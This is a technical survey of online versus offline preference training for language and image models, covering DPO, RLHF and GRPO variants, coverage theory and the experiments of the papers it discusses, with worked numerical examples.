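$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,T\,\omega_t\,\big[\Delta_\theta(x^w)-\Delta_\theta(x^l)\big]\Big)$$

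where $x^w$ and $x^l$ are the preferred and rejected images and $\omega_t$ is a weight for the step. Suppose the reference model's squared error is 0.20 on both. If the trained model's error is 0.18 on the winner and 0.21 on the loser, the bracket equals 0.03. It would also equal 0.03 if the errors were 0.22 and 0.25, although the model would then predict the noise worse in both images. Likelihood displacement therefore has a counterpart in image models.

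Policy-gradient methods avoid the integral in another way. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, which Black, Janner and colleagues published in 2023, treats each denoising step as an action. Every step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution whose mean the network computes, so the density of that step is known exactly. With a reward for the finished image, the update is an ordinary policy gradient:

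$$\mathbb{E}_{x_{0:T}\sim p_\theta}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

Policy gradients for diffusion models work only if the program has recorded the path from noise to image. It can do this for images the model generates but not for images from a dataset, so policy gradients need generated samples. Diffusion-DPO can use any pair of images because it fills in the missing path with added noise. More recent online methods include Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO (both 2025), which adapt GRPO to image and video generators, and DiffusionNFT (2025), which avoids path probabilities by training on noised images.

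### Old and new images for Stable Diffusion

Hu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open model, with offline and online versions of SFT and DPO. The offline versions used images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people wrote prompts and chose between generated images. For the online versions, the current model generated eight images per prompt, and five automatic scorers ranked them. The images with the best and worst average ranks became the winner and loser. SFT used only the winners. The table shows how often each scorer scored the trained model's images higher than the original model's.

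| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, offline | 73.4% | 80.7% | 56.3% | 74.9% | 71.7% |
| SFT, online | 40.4% | 46.6% | 55.0% | 53.2% | 59.3% |
| DPO, offline | 73.3% | 69.8% | 57.1% | 61.7% | 63.4% |
| DPO, online | 77.4% | 82.5% | 60.0% | 81.0% | 73.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO on all five scores, by 3 to 19 points. For SFT the order was reversed, and by the first two scores, online SFT made the model worse. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the images. To save time, they generated the new images in only ten denoising steps, so even the winners were often worse than the images in Pick-a-Pic. SFT trains the model to imitate the winners even when they are poor, whereas DPO can still learn from two poor images as long as one is better than the other.

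Online DPO's advantage is less impressive than it first appears. The five scorers that ranked its training images also judged the results, so it was trained directly to raise the scores used to evaluate it, whereas the offline versions learned from human choices. Offline SFT also beat offline DPO on four of the five scores, although Hu and colleagues write that it falls short of the preference methods. Online DPO's lead over offline SFT is only 2 to 6 points. A fairer comparison would use human judges, or at least a scorer not used in training.

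The paper's own method, Diff.-NPO, changes the reference that DPO compares the trained model with. Instead of the starting model alone, it uses a weighted average of the log-probabilities of the starting model and the model from the previous update. With equal weights, the average win rate over the five scores was 78.5%, compared with 74.8% for online DPO. The win rate was lower when either model got most of the weight. Partly updating the reference evidently helped here, as fully refreshing it helped to keep online DPO stable on maths.

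Another method generates new training images without an outside scorer. In *SAIL*, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) first trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO on 50,000 human-labelled pairs. In each later round, the model generated eight images per prompt, ranked them by its own implicit reward, and trained on the best and worst, mixed with some of the human pairs. After three rounds, its average ImageReward score had risen from 0.07 to 0.23. Diffusion-DPO on about 800,000 human pairs reached 0.21, though it scored slightly higher than SAIL on PickScore. The later rounds used no new human judgments, but they added new prompts and more training as well as new images, so the new images may not account for all of the gain.

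### Offline training with a moving reference

Although online training mostly does better, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) report in *Humanline* that offline training can match it without new samples, with two changes to the loss.

Their argument starts from prospect theory, a theory in behavioural economics about how people judge risky choices. People tend to overweight extreme outcomes, so that someone might treat a 20% chance of winning $100 as if it were 30%. Liu and colleagues propose that people perceive the range of a model's possible outputs in a similarly distorted way, and that training works best on data that follows this perceived distribution. Fresh samples come closer to it than data from other sources, they argue, and PPO's clipping rule happens to imitate part of the distortion. A suitable selection of old data could then do the same job. They call their method "humanline",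 and it makes these changes:

- **Syncing the reference.** Every $k$ updates, the reference policy takes on the learner's weights from just before the update. With $k=1$, it is always one update behind.
- **Clipping each token.** Before the loss sees a token's log-ratio to the reference, the program limits it to between −1.5 and 1.5. A token whose probability has grown or shrunk by a factor of more than about 4.5 therefore contributes nothing to the update.

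They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, GRPO and KTO, a loss for training on single responses labelled good or bad. The same reward model labelled the online and offline data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with the uncorrected win rates in brackets.

| Loss | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1% (16.1%) | 24.8% (20.2%) | 25.0% (23.0%) |
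| KTO | 17.4% (14.1%) | 22.2% (14.7%) | 22.5% (19.5%) |
| GRPO | 15.5% (12.6%) | 25.2% (18.1%) | 25.1% (18.8%) |

Offline training caught up with online training on the length-controlled measure. On the uncorrected measure, it stayed behind with all three losses, though only slightly with GRPO. Offline GRPO with humanline took less than a sixth of the time of online GRPO. Adding the two changes to online training helped only a little.

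Most of the improvement came from syncing the reference. Without syncing, performance was as poor as in ordinary offline training. Clipping was needed to close the rest of the gap. This suggests a simpler explanation than prospect theory. In ordinary DPO, the weight on a pair shrinks as the learner comes to favour the winner more strongly than the reference does. When the reference is only one update behind, the two models are almost identical, so every pair keeps roughly its starting weight of 0.5. A frozen reference hurts offline GRPO even more, because the clipping rule stops training on a token once its probability has moved far enough from the reference in the intended direction, and syncing resets that limit.

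The online runs in this experiment also refreshed their reference policy about every 32 updates, when they generated new data, while the ordinary offline runs never did. Part of the gap between them may therefore come from the refreshed reference rather than from fresh samples. This can't fully explain online training's advantage, because Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed on chat and still saw a large gap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the online baseline for GRPO was also weaker than usual, with only two responses per group.

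The kind of offline data mattered as well. In the main experiment, another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written it, so the data was close to what the learner would have produced at the start. Data from Gemma2-9B, a different model, worked about as well. But when the researchers trained the larger Gemma2-27B with DPO, the choice of source became important:

| Training of Gemma2-27B | Length-controlled win rate |
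|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Offline with humanline, responses by Llama-3-8B | 56.3% |
| Offline with humanline, responses by Gemma2-9B | 67.5% |
| Online | 66.5% |

Liu and colleagues found that the average log-probability of a response's tokens under the starting model is a rough test of whether the data is suitable. The quarter of the data with the lowest values, corresponding to typical token probabilities between 36% and 70%, gave clearly worse results than the rest. Offline data thus seems to work best when it is close to what the model being trained would write. This makes *Humanline* weaker evidence against on-policy data than it first appears, though it is still good evidence that the data needn't be new.

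Liu and colleagues also tried the method on maths with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model. When GRPO generated new answers only every 64 updates, it did significantly worse than when it did so at every update, even though the total amount of data was the same. With humanline, accuracy on Math500 was 59.3% either way. But syncing the reference model at every update made training collapse, and the method worked only with an interval of about 12 to 24 updates. It is unclear why human perception of probability should matter when a program checks the answers, and Liu and colleagues suggest only that the reasoning is still in human language. They also concede that nobody has shown that findings about bets on money apply to the outputs of a generative model.

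### Research agents without online training

Fresh samples are much more expensive when the model has to search the web for each one. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost for a research agent, which answers hard questions by searching, reading pages and combining what it finds. Fifty updates of GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes. Large batches of searches also risked exceeding the search provider's limits.

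OffSeeker is a research agent trained without online reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B was first trained with SFT on 33,000 records of stronger models doing research. The resulting model attempted each task several times, a language model graded the attempts, and the SFT model was then trained with DPO on about 21,000 pairs of better and worse attempts. OffSeeker got 26.6% on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. WebSailor-32B, which is four times as large and was trained with online reinforcement learning, got 25.5%.

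Zhou and colleagues conclude that online reinforcement learning "is not all you need", and for that limited claim the evidence is good. It does not show that online training adds nothing. WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size with online training, beat OffSeeker on three of six benchmarks, including the Chinese BrowseComp, where it got 31.8%. These agents also differ in their starting models and training data. Comparing each agent before and after its last stage of training removes some of those differences:

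| Agent | Last stage | BrowseComp, Chinese | BrowseComp, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | Offline DPO | 24.2% → 26.6% | 10.6% → 12.8% |
| DeepDive-9B | Online reinforcement learning | 15.7% → 15.1% | 5.6% → 6.3% |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | Online reinforcement learning | 28.3% → 44.1% | 24.4% → 35.3% |

Online training barely improved DeepDive but greatly improved WebSailor-v2. The difference might come from the model's size, its first stage of training or the quality of the reinforcement learning setup, but these results don't show which. They do show that offline training has not caught up with online training for research agents in general.

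The saving is also smaller than it looks. Zhou and colleagues list the search costs of training OffSeeker as zero, but somebody had to run the searches behind the 33,000 demonstrations. They report an average of 11 tool calls for such tasks, which implies more than 350,000 calls, not counting failed attempts or the attempts behind the DPO pairs. Other developers can reuse offline data, however, while every online run has to pay for its own searches.

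## What a fixed dataset leaves undetermined

A preference dataset contains judgments about a tiny share of the responses a model could give, but training changes the probabilities of all of them. Song and colleagues used this to explain mathematically why online RLHF can do better than DPO even when both start from the same preference pairs. Their explanation depends on the dataset's coverage, which is how well its responses represent those that a policy of interest would produce.

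### Global and local coverage

Suppose that the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset, as the standard recipe for DPO assumes. The dataset has global coverage if some constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ satisfies, for every possible policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

"Every possible policy" includes one that always gives the same response, so the reference policy must give each response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. An ordinary 200-token response can have a probability below $10^{-60}$, which would require $C_{\text{glo}}$ to be above $10^{60}$.

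Local coverage sets a limit only for policies near the reference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\varepsilon}$$

$C_\varepsilon$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$, but it can still be huge. If a model gives a response with probability $0.01$ and the reference policy gives it with probability $10^{-40}$, the ratio is $10^{38}$, while the KL divergence is only about 0.9. Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem and assume that $C_\varepsilon$ is reasonably small.

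### Different policies with the same DPO loss

Their counterexample for DPO has one prompt and three responses. The reference policy never generates $y_3$, so nobody has judged it. The numbers below illustrate the argument with $\beta=1$ and true rewards of $\ln 1.5$ (about 0.41) for $y_1$ and $\ln 0.5$ (about −0.69) for $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 50% | 0% |
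| Optimal policy | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Possible DPO policy | 67.9% | 22.6% | 9.5% |

The optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities by 1.5 and 0.5. In the last row, DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.1 for both $y_1$ and $y_2$, which multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905. The remaining 9.5% goes to $y_3$. Because the reference policy never generates $y_3$, the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

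Training longer on the same pairs would not help, because the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ already differ by exactly the right amount and the DPO loss is at its minimum. A policy with probabilities of 7.5%, 2.5% and 90% would have the same loss, since the comparisons determine the three-to-one ratio of $y_1$ to $y_2$ but not their total probability. Song and colleagues prove that IPO has the same problem. They show only that such bad policies are compatible with the data, not that training would produce one.

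*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the ambiguity to a simplified regulariser in DPO. The complete regulariser covers all responses and makes the ratio of the model's probability to the reference probability the same for every unlabelled response. Computing it would require going through every possible response, so the paper develops an approximation.

The counterexample relies on a probability of exactly zero, which real networks never give a response. With a small positive probability instead, the penalty is no longer infinite, but a finite dataset can still leave the same ambiguity. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum if the reference policy and the source of the data both give every response some probability, but this result is about the average loss over infinitely many pairs. If $y_3$ has a probability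 of one in a million, a dataset of 10,000 pairs has only a 2% chance of including it, and without it the ambiguity remains. The KL divergence of the DPO policy in the table would then be about 1.1, compared with 0.13 for the optimal policy.

### Why online samples limit the drift

Song and colleagues also prove two positive results. Let $J$ be the RLHF objective with the true reward. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{DPO}}$ be the average squared error of DPO's implicit reward on responses from the reference policy, and let $\varepsilon_r$ be the same error for a separate reward model. Let $R'$ be the largest absolute score the reward model can give.

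- With global coverage, $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{DPO}}}\big)$.
- With local coverage up to a KL divergence of $2R'/\beta$, $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{2R'/\beta}\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}\big)$.

The notation $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times". RLHF therefore needs good data only for policies within a certain distance of the reference.

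That distance follows from the RLHF objective. The reference policy is itself a candidate, with a KL divergence of zero, so the RLHF policy's penalty cannot exceed its gain in learned reward over the reference policy. The learned reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, so the gain is at most $2R'$ and the KL divergence at most $2R'/\beta$. In practice, the penalty works because RLHF samples online. If the model starts to write $y_3$, the response appears among its samples and incurs a large penalty, whereas DPO's regularisation applies only to responses in the dataset.

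The guarantee depends heavily on the limit on rewards. Song and colleagues concede that the counterexample would also defeat RLHF if the reward model could give $y_3$ an unlimited score, but they point out that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. Even with bounded rewards, a reward model can be badly wrong about responses it has no data on. Suppose $y_3$ has a reference probability of one in a million and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 2. With $\beta=1$, the best policy for this reward model produces $y_3$ less than once in 100,000 responses. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, it produces $y_3$ 94% of the time. The second policy's KL divergence of about 13 is well within the theorem's limit of 40, but $C_\varepsilon$ is so large at that distance that the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

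The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because it limits RLHF's reward but not DPO's implicit reward. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, limit the log-probabilities of every policy under consideration and assume that one of these policies fits the preferences exactly. Under these conditions, it is enough for offline methods including DPO and IPO that the data covers the target policy. The limit has to be very loose for long texts, since a 200-token response easily has a log-probability of −139, and a loose limit weakens the guarantee for DPO's logistic loss. IPO's squared loss avoids this problem and did better than DPO's loss in their summarisation test.

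### When an unlabelled response should gain

DPO can usefully move probability to responses that nobody has judged, because networks generalise from features that responses share. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO has no mechanism for making a good response more likely if it is missing from the data, which would be true if a model learned about each response separately.

In an example by Song and colleagues, the reference policy gives three responses equally often. Each response is described by two features, with values (1, 0) for $y_1$, (½, ½) for $y_2$ and (0, 1) for $y_3$. With reward weights of 1 and 10 for the two features, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make $y_1$, a labelled response, the best one.) The dataset compares only $y_1$ and $y_2$, but a model can learn from $y_2$'s wins that the second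 feature is valuable, and $y_3$ has more of it. Likelihood displacement is the right outcome here because $y_3$ has the highest reward. With $\beta=1$, the probability of $y_3$ rises from 33% to 98.9%, while $y_2$ falls to 1.1% and $y_1$ to 0.01%.

They also simulated 100 responses with 16 features and generated 10,000 comparisons among half of them. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the best response more likely, even though it was in the unlabelled half, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely on average. In another simulation, where the responses shared no features, DPO still raised the average probability of the unlabelled responses, although their rewards were random.

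Shared features can also cause errors. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses a toy model that ignores word order and shows that DPO moves probability towards texts made up only of the words that most distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. For example, a vocabulary might have three equally likely words, with "clear answer" labelled as better than "vague answer" in the dataset. If training raises the logit of "clear" by 3 and lowers that of "vague" by 3, the model generates "clear clear" 90% of the time, and the probability of "clear answer" falls from 11% to 4.5%.

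### Penalising drift more effectively

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds unlabelled online samples to DPO. Each update uses a batch of existing preference pairs to compute the usual DPO loss. It also samples new responses from the current model and compares their probabilities under that model and the reference policy to estimate the reverse KL divergence. The update reduces both the DPO loss and this divergence. If the model has drifted towards $y_3$, the divergence term pushes it back towards the reference policy, whether $y_3$ is good or bad.

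The tests of HyPO used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries.

| Model and method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The reduction in drift is clear, but the gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model because both methods varied by about 2.5 points across three runs. In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO scored 30.7% on AlpacaEval after length correction, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the starting model. This version of HyPO also penalised long answers, so the KL penalty may not account for the whole gain. Generating the samples raised the training time from 3 hours to 18. On TL;DR, HyPO's win rate remained below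 PPO's, which Song and colleagues took as a sign that coverage may not explain the whole advantage of online RLHF.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces χPO, an offline method with a stronger penalty than DPO's. It replaces $\log\rho$ in the DPO loss with $\rho+\log\rho$, where $\rho$ is again the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's. The penalty therefore grows with the ratio itself, not just its logarithm. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000. With χPO, the limit is around 11, give or take a constant factor.

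χPO can provably compete with any policy that the data represents well, even if the data represents other policies badly. The proof assumes that the reference policy gives every response some probability and that implicit rewards have a limited range, so it excludes the zero probability in Song and colleagues' counterexample. χPO also limits how much it raises the probability of good responses, so an excellent one that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts will stay rare.

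### How on-policy sampling can improve coverage

HyPO and χPO work around poor coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling from the current model can improve the coverage itself. The paper analyses online DPO in rounds, each of which uses a fresh batch of labelled pairs and keeps the original reference policy. If the batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to the optimal one. Its samples then represent the optimal policy better, so the model learns more from the next batch.

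A simplified form of their bound makes the mechanism easy to follow. Let $d_k$ be the distance between the policy's parameters and the optimal ones after round $k$. Let $C(d)$ be a coverage constant that grows with this distance, and $m$ the batch size, scaled to absorb the other constants. Then

$$d_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(d_k)}{m}$$

Kim and colleagues define coverage through the variation in the responses' features, which can give much smaller constants than Song and colleagues' ratio of probabilities. In the worst case, $C(d)=e^{2d}$. With this value, $m=100$ and a starting distance of 3, the rounds go as follows:

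| Round | Coverage constant at the start | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 55.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

By the same formula, one offline batch of 500 from the starting model would leave a distance of 0.90, and reaching 0.11 would take a batch of about 31,500. But with online batches of only 40, the bound after round 1 would be 3.18, so progress would not be guaranteed.

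An offline method needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ samples in the worst case to get within a distance $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the coverage constant at the start. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $D^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(D/\varepsilon)$, where $D$ is the largest possible starting distance. Poor coverage therefore multiplies the number of samples an offline method needs to reach a given precision, while in online training it mainly increases the number needed to get started. Kim and colleagues also designed a two-round method that mixes the model's samples with a fixed set of responses chosen to be informative about every feature. Choosing that set requires a separate calculation for each prompt.

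The theorem assumes that policies have a simple linear structure and that the annotator's labels follow the true preferences. A reward model fitted to old pairs does not meet the second assumption, and a policy trained on its labels would converge to the preferences that model predicts, including its errors. The theorem therefore better explains why new judgments on new responses help than why PPO with a fixed reward model might beat DPO on the same pairs.

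In a chat experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with labels from a fixed reward model. Its length-controlled score on AlpacaEval rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4% over three rounds of on-policy training. Training for three passes over a single batch of the starting model's responses raised the score to 41.3%, about 70% of the on-policy gain. The on-policy version was trained on three times as many different pairs, which could account for some of its lead.

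### How on-policy training can lose coverage

Online training doesn't always improve coverage. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that REINFORCE can make a model much less likely to produce the best response even while its average reward rises. They call this coverage collapse.

A policy gradient step can raise the average reward while making the best answer less likely. Suppose a model gives the best answer, with a reward of 1, 15% of the time, and the second-best answer, with a reward of 0.9, 55% of the time. The remaining 30% is spread thinly over many answers with a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.645. The policy gradient pushes the best answer's logit up by 0.053 and the second-best answer's by 0.140, because the model gives the second-best answer much more often. After a step of size 1, the average reward rises to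 0.667, but the best answer's probability falls to 14.5%.

The loss here is small and eventually reverses. Huang and colleagues constructed a more severe case, in which the starting model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time, but training then makes that response exponentially unlikely, and recovery takes exponentially many updates. This happens even with exact gradients, so it isn't due to unlucky sampling. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent it either, because a penalty weak enough to allow large improvements also allows this loss.

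One solution is to use a strong penalty but regularly reset the reference to the latest policy. Each stage then makes only a small change, which is easier to optimise accurately, and the changes add up. If the optimisation is accurate enough, then on most prompts the model remains at least half as likely as the starting model to give the best responses.

Kim and colleagues warn against resets of this kind when the goal is to match people's preferences. Each reset applies the reward again, so after ten stages the policy has in effect optimised ten times the reward and may collapse onto a single top-scoring response. They saw a slight decline in REBEL, a method that resets its reference every round, as its AlpacaEval score fell from a peak of 43.8% after three rounds to 42.9% after five. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, want the highest possible reward. Resets therefore seem safer when a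 program can check the answers than when the reward is a rough estimate of what people like.

### Bonuses for exploring

Some methods add a bonus to encourage the model to try responses it would rarely sample. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) gives the general form for methods that put the bonus into reward learning:

$$r_{t+1} = \arg\max_r\Big\{-\ell(r,\mathcal{D}_t) + \alpha\max_\pi J(r,\pi)\Big\}$$

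Here $\ell$ is the reward model's loss on the labels collected so far, $J(r,\pi)$ is the value of the RLHF objective if $r$ were the true reward, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Among rewards that fit the labels about equally well, the formula favours those under which some policy could score highly, so it tends to assign a high reward to an unjudged response like $y_3$. If the model then tries that response and an annotator dislikes it, the new label corrects the estimate. Offline training collects no new labels, so χPO instead avoids poorly covered responses.

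*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) achieves this with a one-line change to online DPO. In a small experiment, it matched DPO variants without such a bonus while using significantly less preference data. However, *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) argues that earlier bonuses can fail to direct a model towards uncertain responses, and proposes a condition for bonuses to meet. The formula above suggests that such failures may occur because the KL penalty in $J$ makes very rare responses count for little. If $y_3$ has a reference probability of one in a million and $\beta=1$, raising its score from 0 to 1 increases the best achievable $J$ by less than two millionths.

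It is also unclear whether a bonus is necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that sampling from the policy that looks best so far has guarantees of the same order as methods with deliberate exploration, and finds similar performance in experiments. This is plausible because a KL penalty stops the optimal policy from reducing any response's probability to zero. But with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, a response that the model gives once in 1,000 attempts could become as rare as one in 22 million, and a normal training run would probably never sample it again.

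## Fresh samples or a separate reward model: what causes the gap

Online RLHF usually uses no human judgments beyond the preference pairs that DPO would train on directly. It still tends to perform better than DPO, and researchers disagree about why.

### Why online training should not help

According to a theorem in information theory, the data processing inequality, no processing of a dataset can add information about the thing the data describes. Here that thing is people's true preferences, $p^*$. The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ depends on these preferences, the reward model $\hat r$ depends on the dataset, and the final policy $\hat\pi$ depends on the reward model. Therefore

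$$I(p^*;\hat\pi)\le I(p^*;\hat r)\le I(p^*;\mathcal{D})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells us about another. Sampling adds nothing either, because the samples come from the model's own probabilities and a random number generator. Swamy and colleagues point out that sampling isn't even necessary in principle. Given a reward model, one could compute the best policy by working backwards from every possible complete response. The detour through a reward model can only lose information, so DPO should do at least as well.

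Swamy and colleagues also proved that the two routes can lead to the same policy. Suppose that reward models can express exactly the functions that policies express as log-probabilities, $\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Fitting a reward model then means searching the same functions with the same loss as fitting a policy directly, so both searches find the same one, $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$. If an entropy bonus $H(\pi)$, which rewards varied output, replaces the KL penalty, reinforcement learning then maximises

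$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big]+H(\pi) = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

The maximum is zero, at $\pi=\hat\pi$, so reinforcement learning returns the same policy as direct fitting. For example, if response A beat response B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the reward model learns a reward gap of $\ln 3$. Reinforcement learning turns this gap into probabilities of 75% and 25%, as direct fitting would.

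The theorem assumes perfect optimisation in both stages, no reference policy, and reward models and policies that express the same functions. Another version includes the reference policy and shows that RLHF and DPO agree. This version also assumes that the network can represent the policies that would fit the data best if any policy were allowed.

The result holds however poor the dataset's coverage is. It is compatible with Song and colleagues' proof that RLHF needs less coverage than DPO, because they limited only the reward model's scores, so their reward models and policies did not express the same functions.

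A weakness of the information argument is that the inequality limits what any method could learn from the data, but a particular method may learn much less. A solved sudoku contains no more information than the unsolved one, yet it is more useful to someone who can't solve it. Similarly, a reward model or a batch of samples might make the information in the preference pairs easier to use.

### The same loss with and without fresh samples

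Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the first controlled test of what causes the gap. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on human choices, then used it to relabel the pairs in four datasets so that the ground truth was known. The datasets contained summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

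The policies had 770 million parameters and started from an SFT model trained on both responses in every pair, so the offline data was already close to what the model would write. Offline training applied the IPO loss to the relabelled pairs, while online training applied it to pairs of new responses from the current policy. A "proxy" preference model, also with 770 million parameters and trained on the same relabelled data, labelled these new pairs. The golden model then judged the trained policies against a strong baseline.

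Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, a measure of how far each policy had drifted from it. With both methods, the win rate first rose with drift and then fell. This over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The win rate fell partly because the proxy became less accurate on the online policy's responses as the policy moved away from the original data.

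At the same drift, online training generally did better, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Offline training had the advantage of being tuned over learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while online training used a single setting throughout. However, the ground truth was a preference model of the same type as the proxy, so it may have been easier for the proxy to learn than real human judgment.

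### Shuffled data and stronger data

Online training might outperform offline training simply because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues shuffled the data saved from an online run and then trained offline on it, so that only the order of the data changed. Training on the shuffled data worked barely better than training on the original offline data on three datasets, but it came close to online training on Chatbot Arena. A little shuffling did no harm, which is consistent with the success of semi-online training.

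In the shuffling test, the offline policy trained on the same responses as the online policy, with the same labels from the proxy reward model. It still fell behind, so the labels alone can't account for the gap.

Poor responses in the offline data could also explain the gap. To test this, Tang and colleagues generated pairs with the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labelled them with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, even better than pairs that contrasted an early and a late online policy. Closeness to the model being trained therefore mattered more than the quality of the responses or the contrast between them.

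A further test suggests that the order of the data doesn't always matter so much. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the better response of each pair. Online training still beat ordinary offline training except on Chatbot Arena, but training on the shuffled data now did about as well as online training. Order may therefore matter mainly for losses that lower the probability of some responses. This would fit Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect, since shuffling gives the model more losing responses that it was already unlikely to write.

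The other test used policies with up to 11 billion parameters. As the policies grew, training on the shuffled data came closer to matching online training on two of the three tasks tested. The gap between online and ordinary offline training also shrank, but much more slowly.

### Better at judging, worse at writing

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also be used as a judge, because its implicit reward ranks any two responses. The proxy was a better judge than the policies. It ranked about 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while offline policies peaked at around 70%. Offline training may therefore fail because the policy is a poor judge.

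Offline policies were better than online policies at identifying the preferred response in a pair. The online policies' accuracy on the original pairs was around 50% or lower, no better than guessing, yet they wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, those that identified the preferred response more accurately did not write noticeably better responses. Even on pairs of their own responses, none of the policies did significantly better than chance.

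Tang and colleagues attribute this to the data each method trains on. Offline training keeps improving the policy's ability to rank the same pairs, often with likelihood displacement as a side effect. In online training, the pairs change as soon as the policy does, so the policy never has time to learn to rank any fixed set well. Instead, training shifts probability towards the better responses among those the policy currently generates.

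They conclude that on-policy sampling is fundamental to alignment, but add that offline methods can catch up if developers keep refreshing the data. Their experiments rule out other explanations better than they establish this one. They never tested fresh samples without a separate preference model, so they could not measure how much each contributes.

### Why judging may be easier to learn

Swamy and colleagues object that Tang and colleagues' conclusion lacks a mechanism, since the labels on fresh samples are only guesses based on old data. They instead propose the generation-verification gap, the idea that recognising a good solution is often simpler than producing one. They argue that a preference dataset may be large enough to teach a network a simple reward but too small to teach it the best policy directly.

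A policy is more complicated because it has to choose each token with all possible continuations in mind. With an entropy bonus and $\beta=1$, the best logit for token $a$ after the partial response $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ starting with }s,a}e^{r(x,y)}$$

Suppose a response can start with "The" or "A", and each word has two possible continuations. The continuations of "The" have rewards of 2 and 0, and those of "A" both have a reward of 1. A reward model only has to score the four finished responses. The policy must also give the first word the right probability, which requires summing the exponentiated rewards over each word's continuations. The sum is $e^2+e^0=8.4$ for "The" and $e^1+e^1=5.4$ for "A", so "The" should get a probability of $8.4/(8.4+5.4)$, or 61%. In real text, each sum runs over a huge number of continuations.

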